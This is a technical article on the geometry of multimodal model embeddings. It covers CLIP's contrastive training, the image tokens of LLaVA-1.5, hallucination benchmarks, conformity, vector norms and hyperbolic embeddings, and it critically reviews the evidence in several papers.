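# Probing and using the internal structure of multimodal models

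## How models turn images and text into vectors

A multimodal model is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data, such as images, text, sound or video. The most widely studied ones combine images with text. They match photographs to captions, answer questions about a picture, or describe it in words. The network represents a photograph, a patch of a photograph, a caption or a fragment of a word as a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each layer computes new vectors from the old ones.

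The model learns these numbers in training and nobody chooses their meanings in advance, so researchers have to work backwards from the finished vectors to find out what information the model has extracted from a picture. They measure the vectors, fit classifiers to them, translate them into words, or delete some of them or add something to them and see what the model writes.

Most of this research concerns two designs. A dual encoder turns a whole image into one vector and a whole caption into another, and compares the two. A vision-language model (VLM) feeds a few hundred image vectors into a language model, which writes text about the image. Many VLMs contain the image half of a dual encoder, so this section starts with the dual encoder.

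### Length and direction

Two measurements come up constantly. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it ignores their lengths:

$$\|u\| = \sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_d^2}, \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The vectors a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3) have norms 5, 10 and 5. The cosine of a and b is 50/(5 × 10) = 1, because b is twice a. The cosine of a and c is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. So b is nearer to a by cosine, but c is nearer by straight-line distance, at about 1.4 from a compared with 5 for b.

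Normalising a vector means dividing it by its norm, which gives it length 1. Both a and b become (0.6, 0.8). Normalised vectors all lie on a sphere, and the squared distance between two of them, u and v, equals 2 − 2cos(u, v). The closer two normalised vectors are, the higher their cosine similarity.

### The dual encoder

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced the best-known dual encoder, OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). They trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a model to write each caption word by word, but this was slow. Training a model only to match captions to images achieved the same recognition ability with much less computation.

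For a batch of N image-caption pairs, CLIP's image encoder turns each image into a vector, and its text encoder, a 12-layer transformer in its base size, does the same for each caption. A learned matrix on each side maps these vectors into a shared space, where CLIP normalises them to length 1 to produce the embeddings. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gives an N × N table with the N true pairs on the diagonal. With the batch size of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, the table has more than a billion entries.

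The training loss rewards high values on the diagonal relative to the rest. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named this kind of loss InfoNCE and applied it to speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments. For normalised image embeddings x and text embeddings y, the image-to-text half is

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

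The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all N. If every similarity were equal, the loss would be log N, about 10.4 for CLIP's batch size. The loss falls towards 0 as the probabilities of the right captions approach 1. CLIP averages this loss with a second one, calculated the same way, for matching each caption to the right image.

Training with the InfoNCE loss pushes the score for an image and a caption towards the ratio between the caption's probability given that image and its probability in general. Van den Oord and colleagues derived a lower bound on mutual information from this loss. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information, which would make a low loss an unreliable measure of how much information images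 and captions share. The paper's modified loss estimated mutual information more accurately but gave no better representations for later tasks.

The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 with the image and a wrong one has 0.25. At τ = 1, the model gives the right caption e^0.05, or about 1.05, times the probability of the wrong one. At τ = 0.07 the ratio is about 2, and at τ = 0.01 it is about 148. CLIP learns τ during training, starting from 0.07, with a lower limit of 0.01. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the final value as 0.01, so τ reached that limit.

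A low temperature also puts nearly all of the corrective push on the most similar wrong partners. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, showed that each wrong partner's share of the push is proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its similarity, so at very high τ every wrong partner gets the same push. In their experiments, models learned nothing useful in the limit τ → 0, and in the limit of infinite τ they learned clearly worse features than at an ordinary temperature. Even a moderately low temperature can be a problem, because the most similar "wrong" partner is often another picture of the same kind of thing, and the loss pushes the two apart. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, embeddings trained at τ = 0.07 spread out more evenly, while those trained at 0.2 kept tighter clusters. Wang and Liu worked with image-only models, but CLIP's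 loss has the same form.

A trained CLIP model can sort images into classes it never had labelled examples for, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, for instance "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet." CLIP embeds the captions and the image, then picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the image. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5.

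Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere, so a photograph lands some distance from its own caption. This separation comes partly from the starting weights and partly from the loss. Liang and colleagues named it the modality gap and define it as the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. For CLIP, on 5,000 pairs from MSCOCO (a collection of everyday photographs with human captions and object outlines), that difference has a length of 0.82 on a sphere of radius 1.

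### The vision-language model

A dual encoder can rank captions but can't write them, so a VLM uses a language model to generate text. Much of the evidence about the internal structure of VLMs comes from LLaVA-1.5. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this model, which combines a CLIP image encoder, a small connecting network and the language model Vicuna.

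LLaVA-1.5 resizes an image to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. This gives 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each with 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). The image encoder, which has 24 layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), turns the patches into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. CLIP's own training condenses an image into a single embedding and uses that embedding in the InfoNCE comparison. LLaVA takes the whole grid of patch vectors instead, so the language model does not receive the vectors that were compared in CLIP's training.

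A network called the projector then maps each patch vector into the language model's space. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports an input of 576 × 1,024 numbers and an output of 576 × 5,120, where 5,120 is the width of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. The original LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for this step, while LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers with a nonlinear function between them. This change raised the score on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about pictures, from 1323.8 to 1355.2. Adding one dataset of question-and-answer pairs had raised it much more, from 809.6 to 1197.0.

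The 576 output vectors are the image tokens. They are harder to match to words than text tokens are, because a text token starts as an entry in a fixed vocabulary, while an image token can be any vector. LLaVA places the image tokens before the embedded text. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) writes this input as X = [E_A; E_T], where E_A is the adapted image vectors and E_T is the embedded text. A 12-token question therefore gives the language model 588 vectors. In Vicuna, each position can use information only from earlier positions, so the vectors at the question positions can include information from the image, but those at the image positions are the same whatever the question is.

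Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages. They first used 558,000 image-text pairs to align the image vectors with the word vectors, then trained on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The first kind of training works surprisingly well on its own. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the projector for each of nine pairings of three image encoders with three language models. An automatic grader gave the resulting captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, against 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf VLM.

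Other VLMs use the same design but produce different numbers of image tokens. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL3.5-14B starts from 448 × 448 pixels and merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one, which leaves 256 image tokens per view. *Moving Beyond Diversity* (2026) reports that LLaVA-NeXT produces 2,880 at 672 × 672 pixels, five times as many as LLaVA-1.5. The same paper describes a model built on Qwen2.5 whose token count varies with the size and shape of the image. Findings about LLaVA-1.5's image tokens may therefore not apply to models that compress or tile the image, and nobody outside the companies can examine the internals of the largest commercial systems to check.

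### Hidden states and the running sum

Once the vectors are inside the language model, they are called hidden states. The hidden state at layer l and position i is the vector that represents token i after l layers. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers. Each layer contains a self-attention block, which moves information between positions, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

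Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it, so a hidden state is a running sum of everything the blocks have contributed so far. Before a block reads the sum, the model rescales a copy of it. This design is Pre-Norm, which Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, write as

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

where F is the block. The original transformer used Post-Norm, which rescales the sum itself after each addition. Pre-Norm leaves the sum alone, and that makes deep networks easier to train.

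Many current language models rescale with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its D entries and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by learned gains g:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\|x\|^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries first and adds a learned offset at the end. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm maps both a = (3, 4) and b = (6, 8) to about (0.85, 1.13), so the block computes the same update for each.

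Length still matters because the update is added to the unscaled sum. Adding an update of (4, −3) turns a by 45 degrees but b by only 27. Long hidden states therefore change direction more slowly than short ones. This affects LLaVA-1.5, where image tokens enter the language model with an average norm near 40, compared with about 1 for text tokens.

Norms also tend to grow with depth, since no step scales the sum back down. For example, if a starting vector and 24 updates each have norm 1 and are all perpendicular, their sum has norm √25 = 5. Real updates vary in size and aren't perpendicular, but Li and colleagues describe the same accumulation in Pre-Norm networks, including image encoders.

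After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by an output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again.

### Measuring hallucination

VLMs sometimes describe things that the image does not show. Researchers call this hallucination, and many attempts to improve VLMs by editing their vectors try to reduce it. Researchers mostly measure it with two tests, both of which have weaknesses that matter when interpreting the results.

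*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) proposed CHAIR, which counts invented objects in free-form captions. CHAIR_i is the share of all mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIR_s is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. In the paper's opening example, a model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the three objects was wrong, so CHAIR_i is 0.33, and CHAIR_s for that one caption is 1.00. CHAIR uses a list of synonyms to match words to 80 types of object from MSCOCO ("player" counts as "person"), so it misses invented objects outside those 80 types.

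CHAIR depends heavily on how much the model writes. If each object mention independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with 5 mentions contains an error 23% of the time, and one with 15 mentions 54% of the time. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) changed the prompt from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image". The original LLaVA's average caption length rose from 64.3 to 90.7, and its CHAIR_s rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Researchers now often ask for long captions. For instance, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) requests a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. A method can improve a model's CHAIR score just by shortening its captions, so the score is hard to interpret without caption lengths.

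The same dissatisfaction led Li, Du and their co-authors to develop POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half the questions name an object that is in the image. The other half name absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset (the "popular" setting), or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image (the "adversarial" setting). *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 500 images from each of three datasets and six questions per image in each setting, or 27,000 questions in all.

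POPE scores should be compared with those of a model that always answers yes, which gets 50% accuracy but an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 66.7, high enough to be mistaken for moderate ability. The original LLaVA was close to this baseline in the random setting, where it answered yes 95% of the time, with 54% accuracy and an F1 of 68.65. LLaVA-1.5-7B reaches F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 in the random, popular and adversarial settings. When a model answers yes too often, any change that makes it answer yes less often can raise its score without improving its ability to recognize what is in the image.

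### Present, readable, used, useful for change

The claim that a VLM's vectors "encode" a dog in a photograph could mean four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The vector may contain information about the dog in the sense that some procedure, however complicated, can recover it. This is a weak claim, because the same is true of the raw pixels.

The presence of a dog in a picture may be readable from the picture's vector, meaning that a simple procedure chosen beforehand can recover it. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe. They freeze the model, collect its vectors for pictures with and without dogs, train a linear classifier on those vectors and test it on new pictures. If the probe fails, the vectors may still contain the information. When van den Oord and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify speech sounds from their model's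 vectors, it reached 64.6% accuracy. A classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same vectors, so they contained some information that a linear probe could not extract.

A model may not use the information about a dog that its vectors contain. Radford and colleagues found that on most datasets CLIP's zero-shot classification scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier trained on CLIP's own image embeddings. The embeddings contained information that CLIP's comparison of images with captions did not use, though the linear classifier also had the advantage of being trained on each dataset's labels. To show that a model uses the information about the dog, researchers need to intervene. They delete or overwrite the part of the vectors that carries it, run the model again and check whether it stops mentioning a dog. They also need a control, because deleting an equal amount of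 anything else might have the same effect.

Finally, the vectors may be useful for changing the model's behaviour. Researchers can add a vector, called a steering vector, to the hidden states while the model runs. If adding a "dog" vector makes the model write about dogs, the steering works, but the vector may simply push the output towards the word "dog", along a direction that the model doesn't use when it processes an image of a dog. Liang and colleagues' work on CLIP leaves a similar question open. They improved zero-shot accuracy on several tasks by changing the distance between image and text embeddings. This shows that the distance affects performance, but not whether it encodes anything about a picture.

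| Kind of study | What researchers do | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of geometry | Compare positions, norms and angles | A pattern in the vectors; a property is present if the pattern tracks it |
| Theory checked by training | Derive a prediction, then train models with one part changed | The changed part affects what the model learns |
| Trained probe | Fit a classifier to frozen vectors | The property is readable by that type of classifier |
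| Decoding into words | Match hidden states to vocabulary or text vectors | The property is readable in the language model's own terms |
| Sparse dictionary | Rewrite vectors as sums of a few learned directions | The property is readable from one or a few directions |
| Removal experiment | Delete or overwrite vectors and rerun the model | The model uses what was there, if control deletions do less harm |
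| Steering trial | Add a vector and measure the output | The vector is useful for changing the model, on the tasks tested |

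## What the position and length of an embedding show

CLIP normalises its vectors before comparing them, so its training loss does not depend on their lengths. The encoders' raw vectors still differ in length, and some image generators and editing tools use them unnormalised. Researchers have measured both raw and normalised vectors in trained models to find out whether a vector's position or length depends on what the picture or caption is about.

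### Two shells away from the origin

Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured the raw vectors that CLIP ViT-B/32 produces for the 5,000-image MSCOCO validation set. Each vector has 512 coordinates.

Image and caption embeddings form two separate groups. Levi and Gilboa scored each coordinate by the gap between its average for images and its average for captions, relative to its spread. For nine coordinates, the gap is so large that they almost label the input as an image or a caption. A linear classifier that used only coordinates 93 and 134 separated images from captions with 100% accuracy. Two coordinates were also enough in a larger CLIP model, whose embeddings have 768 coordinates.

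Each group forms a thin shell. After Levi and Gilboa subtracted the average image vector from every image vector, the lengths of the resulting vectors averaged 7.59, with a variance of 0.19 (a standard deviation of about 0.44). Most images are therefore between 6.7 and 8.5 from the centre, and none are close to it. The number of dimensions helps explain this. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of 512 squared deviations, and in a sum that long the large and small terms tend to balance out. For comparison, a vector of 512 independent standard normal values has an average length of 22.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

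CLIP's vectors differ from that simple case. Levi and Gilboa rescaled them so that the coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance. The average length was then about 22, as expected, but the standard deviation of the lengths was more than 4, roughly six times what normally distributed coordinates would give. Before the rescaling, a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, so the shells are ellipsoids rather than spheres, and they are tilted because the coordinates are correlated.

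Both shells are centred well away from the origin. The average image vector is 0.94 times as long as the image shell's radius, and the average caption vector is 1.03 times as long as the caption shell's radius. A few coordinates with large averages account for most of this offset. Each image vector is the sum of the average image vector, which is about 7.1 long, and an individual part about 7.6 long. These two parts are close to perpendicular, so a typical image vector is about 10.4 long. Because all images share the first part, two unrelated photographs have an average cosine of about 0.47 (7.1² divided by 10.4²), compared with 0 for a shell centred on the origin. Liang and colleagues had earlier described the same crowding of directions on the normalised sphere as a cone effect.

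### Conformity

The offset means that some vectors point closer to the average direction than others. Levi and Gilboa introduced a measure called conformity, which is the average cosine similarity between one item and all the other items in a set. For N items with normalised vectors u₁ to u_N, whose mean is ū, the conformity of item j is

$$C_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq j} u_j \cdot u_k = \frac{N\,(u_j \cdot \bar{u}) - 1}{N-1} = \frac{N\,\|\bar{u}\|\cos(u_j,\bar{u}) - 1}{N-1}$$

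The sum of u_j · u_k over all k equals N times u_j · ū, and the −1 removes the item's similarity to itself. With thousands of items this correction is tiny, so conformity is approximately ‖ū‖ times the cosine between the item and the mean. Calculating it for 5,000 images therefore takes 5,000 comparisons with the mean, instead of about 12.5 million pairwise comparisons.

This relation is exact if ū is the mean of the normalised vectors. Levi and Gilboa used the mean of the raw vectors, which gives longer vectors more weight, so their relation is approximate. The approximation is very good because the vectors have similar lengths. The correlation between conformity and the cosine with the mean was 0.9998 for both images and captions.

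The main text of their paper inverts the slopes, giving conformity as 1.461 times the cosine with the mean for images and 1.411 times for captions. A typical image has a cosine of about 0.68 with the mean, so a slope of 1.461 would give it a conformity of 1.00, which would require every image to point in the same direction. The paper's appendix notes the reversal and derives a slope of μ/√(μ² + R²), where μ is the length of the mean vector and R is the radius of the shell. The correct slopes are the reciprocals, about 0.68 for images and 0.71 for captions. A typical image then has a conformity of 0.68 × 0.68, or about 0.47, which matches the average cosine calculated from the offset.

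Conformity is closeness to the mean, apart from a small approximation, so the 0.9998 correlation is not evidence that themes common in the training data lie close to the mean. Levi and Gilboa predicted that they would, and offered the conformity results as confirmation. Testing the prediction requires a separate measure of how common a theme is, such as a count from the training data, but OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data.

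The remaining evidence is a set of examples. In MSCOCO, high-conformity images show ordinary scenes that could be anywhere, while low-conformity images often show a distinctive person or object. Among the drawings in ImageNet-R, a collection of sketches and other renditions of objects, simple and clean ones have high conformity, and ones covered in writing have low conformity. The examples from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, are harder to interpret because the appendix text describes the high-conformity images as plain or repetitive, while a figure caption there describes the low-conformity images as the ones with little information.

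*CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) compared conformity with other measures, including an estimate of how likely an image is that another research group had derived from rescaled CLIP vectors. Images far from the mean tended to have lower likelihoods, with a correlation of −0.63. This supports the link between position and rarity, although both measures come from CLIP.

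Uchiyama and colleagues' own measure was information gain, which is how much seeing an image changes the probabilities of all the captions, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. They estimated it from the probability ratios that InfoNCE training builds into CLIP's similarities. The captions of high-gain images were more varied. In the tenth of images with the lowest gain, the 2,500 most common three-word sequences made up 60% of all three-word sequences in the captions, compared with about half or less in the other groups. But information gain had a correlation of only −0.26 with conformity, so an image can have a typical position and still change the caption probabilities a lot.

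### Why common content might be near the mean

Levi and Gilboa's explanation relies on false negatives, which are images and captions that fit each other but are not paired in the dataset. Suppose a batch contains ten photographs of people skiing. The caption "a man skiing down a slope" fits most of them, but the loss counts only one as correct. Since nothing in the caption identifies that one, the model can keep the loss low by giving all ten a moderately high similarity. It can do this by placing the caption's vector near the mean direction, where it has a fairly high cosine with everything. A caption about something rare has few false negatives, so the model can move it away from the mean and give its own image a much higher score than the others.

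This only works if the shell is not centred on the origin. Levi and Gilboa drew 1,000 random vectors with 512 coordinates, first centred on the origin and then on the point (10, 5, 5, 0, 0, …). With the centre at the origin, the mean vector was about as similar to the others as the most extreme vector was, but with the shifted centre it was much more similar. The shifted centre has length 12.2 and a typical vector drawn around it has length 25.7, so the average cosine between the mean direction and these vectors is about 0.48, compared with about 0.23 between two of the vectors chosen at random.

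They then tested whether CLIP's actual offset is the best one for its loss. They moved every image vector by a multiple of the mean image vector m,

$$v' = v - \alpha m$$

and left the captions where they were. At α = 0 nothing changes, at α = 1 the image shell is centred on the origin, and at α = −1 its offset doubles. They calculated CLIP's loss for the whole validation set as a single batch. Moving the shell towards the origin lowered the loss for the images that CLIP had matched correctly and raised it for those it had matched wrongly. The total was lowest near α = 0. Moving the captions instead, or both groups at once, gave similar results.

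This evidence is weaker than it seems, because CLIP's training adjusted all of its weights together to reduce this same loss, so almost no simple change to the finished model's vectors should lower it much. The experiment shows that the offset suits the rest of the trained model, but a model trained from the start with centred shells might do just as well. Levi and Gilboa extend their argument to the modality gap because a common image can have an unusual caption, so the two need different distances from their respective means, but there are several rival explanations for the gap.

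### What length tracks

Although the loss does not depend on length, training can still change it. The gradient of the cosine between u and v with respect to u is

$$\nabla_u \cos(u,v) = \frac{1}{\|u\|}\left(\frac{v}{\|v\|} - \cos(u,v)\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right)$$

This gradient is perpendicular to u, so a step along it makes u longer. For example, a perpendicular step of length 1 lengthens a vector from 5 to √26, about 5.1. Vectors for inputs that resemble many training examples get more of these steps, so they should end up longer. This is only a tendency, because training changes the network's weights and not the vectors themselves.

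Image-only models behave as this argument predicts. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) trained two of them, SimCLR and SimSiam, on CIFAR-10. New CIFAR-10 images had slightly shorter vectors than the training images, and images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, had much shorter ones. Training on CIFAR-100 and testing on CIFAR-10 gave the same pattern, so in these models a short vector is a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

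Levi and Gilboa reported nearly the opposite for CLIP's captions. The longest caption vectors in MSCOCO belong to unusual captions, such as "I am not sure what this image is". The evidence is anecdotal, consisting of a histogram of vector lengths and some examples. The paper does not measure how rare the captions are or how strongly rarity correlates with length.

The example, "I am not sure what this image is", is unusual as a caption but doesn't describe the picture. If a long vector meant that CLIP could match a caption to its image with high confidence, this caption should have had a short one. When Uchiyama and colleagues ranked the MSCOCO captions by information gain in a different CLIP model, it was among the bottom 12, and most of the others were also notes from annotators who couldn't see or identify the picture. Captions that described specific signs, such as one reading "Princess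 Parking Only", ranked highest. The top 12 all scored 8.5172, which is the natural logarithm of 5,000 and the highest value the estimate can reach with 5,000 images. The ranking therefore cannot order the most specific captions, although it can identify very vague ones.

For images, the same study found that longer vectors tend to be more typical. Raw length had a correlation of −0.73 with distance from the mean of the normalised vectors. Part of this follows from the off-centre shell. If every image were exactly R from the centre, the cosine between an image vector of length L and the mean would be

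$$\cos = \frac{L^2 + \mu^2 - R^2}{2\mu L}$$

With Levi and Gilboa's values for images, a vector of length 10 would have a cosine of 0.65 with the mean, and one of length 11 would have a cosine of 0.73. On a shell like this, length and conformity are nearly the same measurement, so a correlation between length and typicality adds little to what researchers could learn from the angles. This also makes unusual captions with long embeddings harder to explain. Their embeddings either lie farther from the centre than the rest of the caption shell or have high conformity despite the captions' odd content, and Levi and Gilboa's examples do not show which.

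Length might instead reflect the technical quality of a photograph. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the length of CLIP's image vectors with human ratings of sharpness, noise and other defects. They described the link as strong, but the rank correlations were modest, at 0.30, 0.19 and 0.35 on three datasets. Length also varied with the content of a picture even when quality was about the same.

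To reduce the effect of content, Liao and colleagues replaced the norm with a score. They took the absolute value of each coordinate, divided it by the standard deviation of the coordinates, applied a transformation similar to a square root and averaged the results. This score had correlations of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.56 with the human ratings. Combining it with the usual method, which checks whether an image is closer to "a good photo" or "a bad photo", raised the correlation on KonIQ-10k, a dataset of ordinary photographs, from 0.68 to 0.76.

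But as the paper prints the formula, the score measures how evenly a vector's size is spread over its coordinates, not the vector's length. Doubling every coordinate also doubles their standard deviation, so the division leaves the score almost unchanged. Normalisation preserves this evenness, so the improvement is not evidence that CLIP loses something useful when it discards length.

In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) tested whether embedding length helps CLIP find the right image or caption. In pretrained CLIP on MSCOCO, matching and non-matching items had about the same average length. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, was about 0 for both images and captions. Ranking by the dot product, which multiplies the cosine by the lengths, gave worse retrieval than ranking by the cosine alone.

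They also trained CLIP models from scratch with different losses. Some learned only to find the right image for a caption, and not the right caption for an image, using a loss in which the length of an image's embedding could raise the image's score. The table shows how often each model ranked the right image first.

| Training loss | Cohen's d for image length | Right image first, by cosine | Right image first, by dot product |
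|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions, normalised (standard CLIP) | −0.55 | 28.0% | 26.3% |
| Both directions, not normalised | −0.65 | 19.1% | 19.5% |
| Caption to image only, captions normalised | 2.11 | 17.6% | 23.4% |
| Caption to image only, not normalised | 1.31 | 13.5% | 16.7% |

With the one-directional losses, matching images had much longer vectors, and using length improved retrieval, so whether length indicates a match depends on the loss. The one-directional models were still worse overall than the standard one, and the third model in the table found the right caption for an image only 1.9% of the time by cosine. Feng and Watanabe describe d as about 0 for the two-directional models, but the values of −0.55 and −0.65 are moderate differences by the usual standards and mean that matching images had shorter vectors.

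These results concern matching images with captions, and vector length is unlikely to help with that on MSCOCO. A longer vector increases the size of an image's score for every caption, which is useful only if some images are the right answer more often than others. In MSCOCO, each image is the right answer for only its own five captions. Length could still be related to rarity or quality, even if it doesn't help retrieval.

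Frozen CLIP embeddings contain information about how ambiguous a caption is, and researchers can extract it without using the embedding's length. *GeoFlowVLM* (2026) models the distribution of image embeddings that could go with a given caption. A wide distribution means many different images fit. CLIP ranked the right image first for 59.8% of the captions this method classed as specific and 30.0% of those it classed as ambiguous, compared with 48.5% overall. Captions with wide distributions are therefore harder for CLIP to match, but estimating the distributions requires an additional model on top of CLIP.

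### Comparing generators, choosing data and editing images

Levi and Gilboa proposed conformity as a measure of how varied a generator's output is. A collection's average conformity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of its embeddings, so a generator that always produced the same picture would score 1. They compared real MSCOCO images with images that two OpenAI generators, GLIDE and unCLIP, had made from the MSCOCO captions. GLIDE's images had the highest conformity, followed by unCLIP's and then the real images. Of the two captioning systems they compared, ClipCap wrote common captions, while Caption Reward wrote captions with even lower conformity than those of human annotators.

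Low conformity is not always a good sign, because a generator could also lower its score by producing odd or broken images that resemble nothing else. The comparison is also biased, because unCLIP generates images from CLIP embeddings and Caption Reward used CLIP's scores as its training signal. Measuring conformity with an unrelated image encoder would be fairer.

Uchiyama and colleagues used distance from the mean to choose training data. From a large pool of image-caption pairs, they kept the quarter whose captions were farthest from the mean caption and trained a small CLIP model on them. The model reached 3.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 2.5% for a model trained on the whole pool. When they instead kept the quarter whose images were farthest from the mean image, accuracy fell to 1.1%. Choosing pairs by how well the image and caption matched gave 5.1%. These models were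 all very weak, so the results may not hold at a normal scale, but they suggest that unusual images are not especially good training examples.

The position of the mean can also be used in image editing. A common way to blend two images is to interpolate between their CLIP vectors and have unCLIP turn the result into a picture. The standard formula, spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), moves along an arc around the origin. For vectors a and b at an angle Ω, the point a fraction θ of the way along is

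$$\mathrm{SLERP}(a,b,\theta) = \frac{\sin((1-\theta)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,a + \frac{\sin(\theta\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,b$$

Blends made this way often show a different object or person at each step. Levi and Gilboa proposed vertical SLERP, which subtracts a multiple of the mean image vector m before interpolating and adds it back afterwards:

$$\mathrm{vSLERP}(a,b,\theta,\alpha) = \mathrm{SLERP}(a-\alpha m,\; b-\alpha m,\; \theta) + \alpha m$$

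The user fixes θ and varies α. At α = 0 the method is ordinary SLERP, and at α = 1 the arc goes around the centre of the image shell. Suppose the centre is m = (3, 0) and the images are at a = (3, 4) and b = (7, 0), both 4 from the centre. Halfway along, ordinary SLERP gives about (5.6, 2.2), which is only 3.4 from the centre. This is inside the shell, where there are no real images. With α = 1 the halfway point is about (5.8, 2.8), which is still 4 from the centre. As α becomes very large, the arc flattens into a straight line between the two images.

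Levi and Gilboa's examples include a lamp blended with a vase and the basketball player Kevin Durant blended with LeBron James. In these examples, changing α produced variations of one object or person in different poses with roughly the same background. The method needs no training or optimisation. The evidence consists of selected pictures, and Levi and Gilboa report no user ratings or measurements of how often the identity stays the same.

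### Models that train distance to express specificity

In CLIP, any link between length and content is a by-product of training. *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations* (2023) introduced MERU, a dual encoder whose loss is designed to place general captions such as "a dog" near the origin, more detailed captions farther out, and the photographs that fit them farther out still. CLIP's embeddings all lie on a sphere that does not include the origin, so it has no natural place for the most general concept.

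MERU puts its embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the origin. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes how this leaves space for one general concept to connect to many specific ones. Each embedding has a spatial part and one additional coordinate, called time. The model compares two embeddings x and y using the Lorentz inner product,

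$$\langle x,y\rangle_{\mathcal{L}} = x_{\text{space}} \cdot y_{\text{space}} - x_{\text{time}}\,y_{\text{time}}, \qquad d(x,y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\,\mathrm{arccosh}\big(-c\,\langle x,y\rangle_{\mathcal{L}}\big)$$

where c sets the curvature. MERU's contrastive loss is like CLIP's, except that it uses the negative of the distance d in place of cosine similarity.

A second loss creates the hierarchy. Each caption t has a cone that opens away from the origin, and the image x that belongs to the caption should be inside it. The half-width of the cone and the loss are

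$$\mathrm{aper}(t) = \sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{2K}{\sqrt{c}\,\|t_{\text{space}}\|}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{entail}} = \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{ext}(x,t) - \mathrm{aper}(t)\big)$$

Here ext(x, t) is the angle between the image and the cone's axis, measured at the caption, and K is a constant, 0.1 in MERU. The loss is zero when the image is inside the cone. With c = 1, a caption whose spatial part has length 0.4 has a cone with a half-width of 30 degrees, while one with length 2 has a half-width of under 6 degrees. A caption that fits many different photographs needs a wide cone to contain them all, so training moves it towards the origin.

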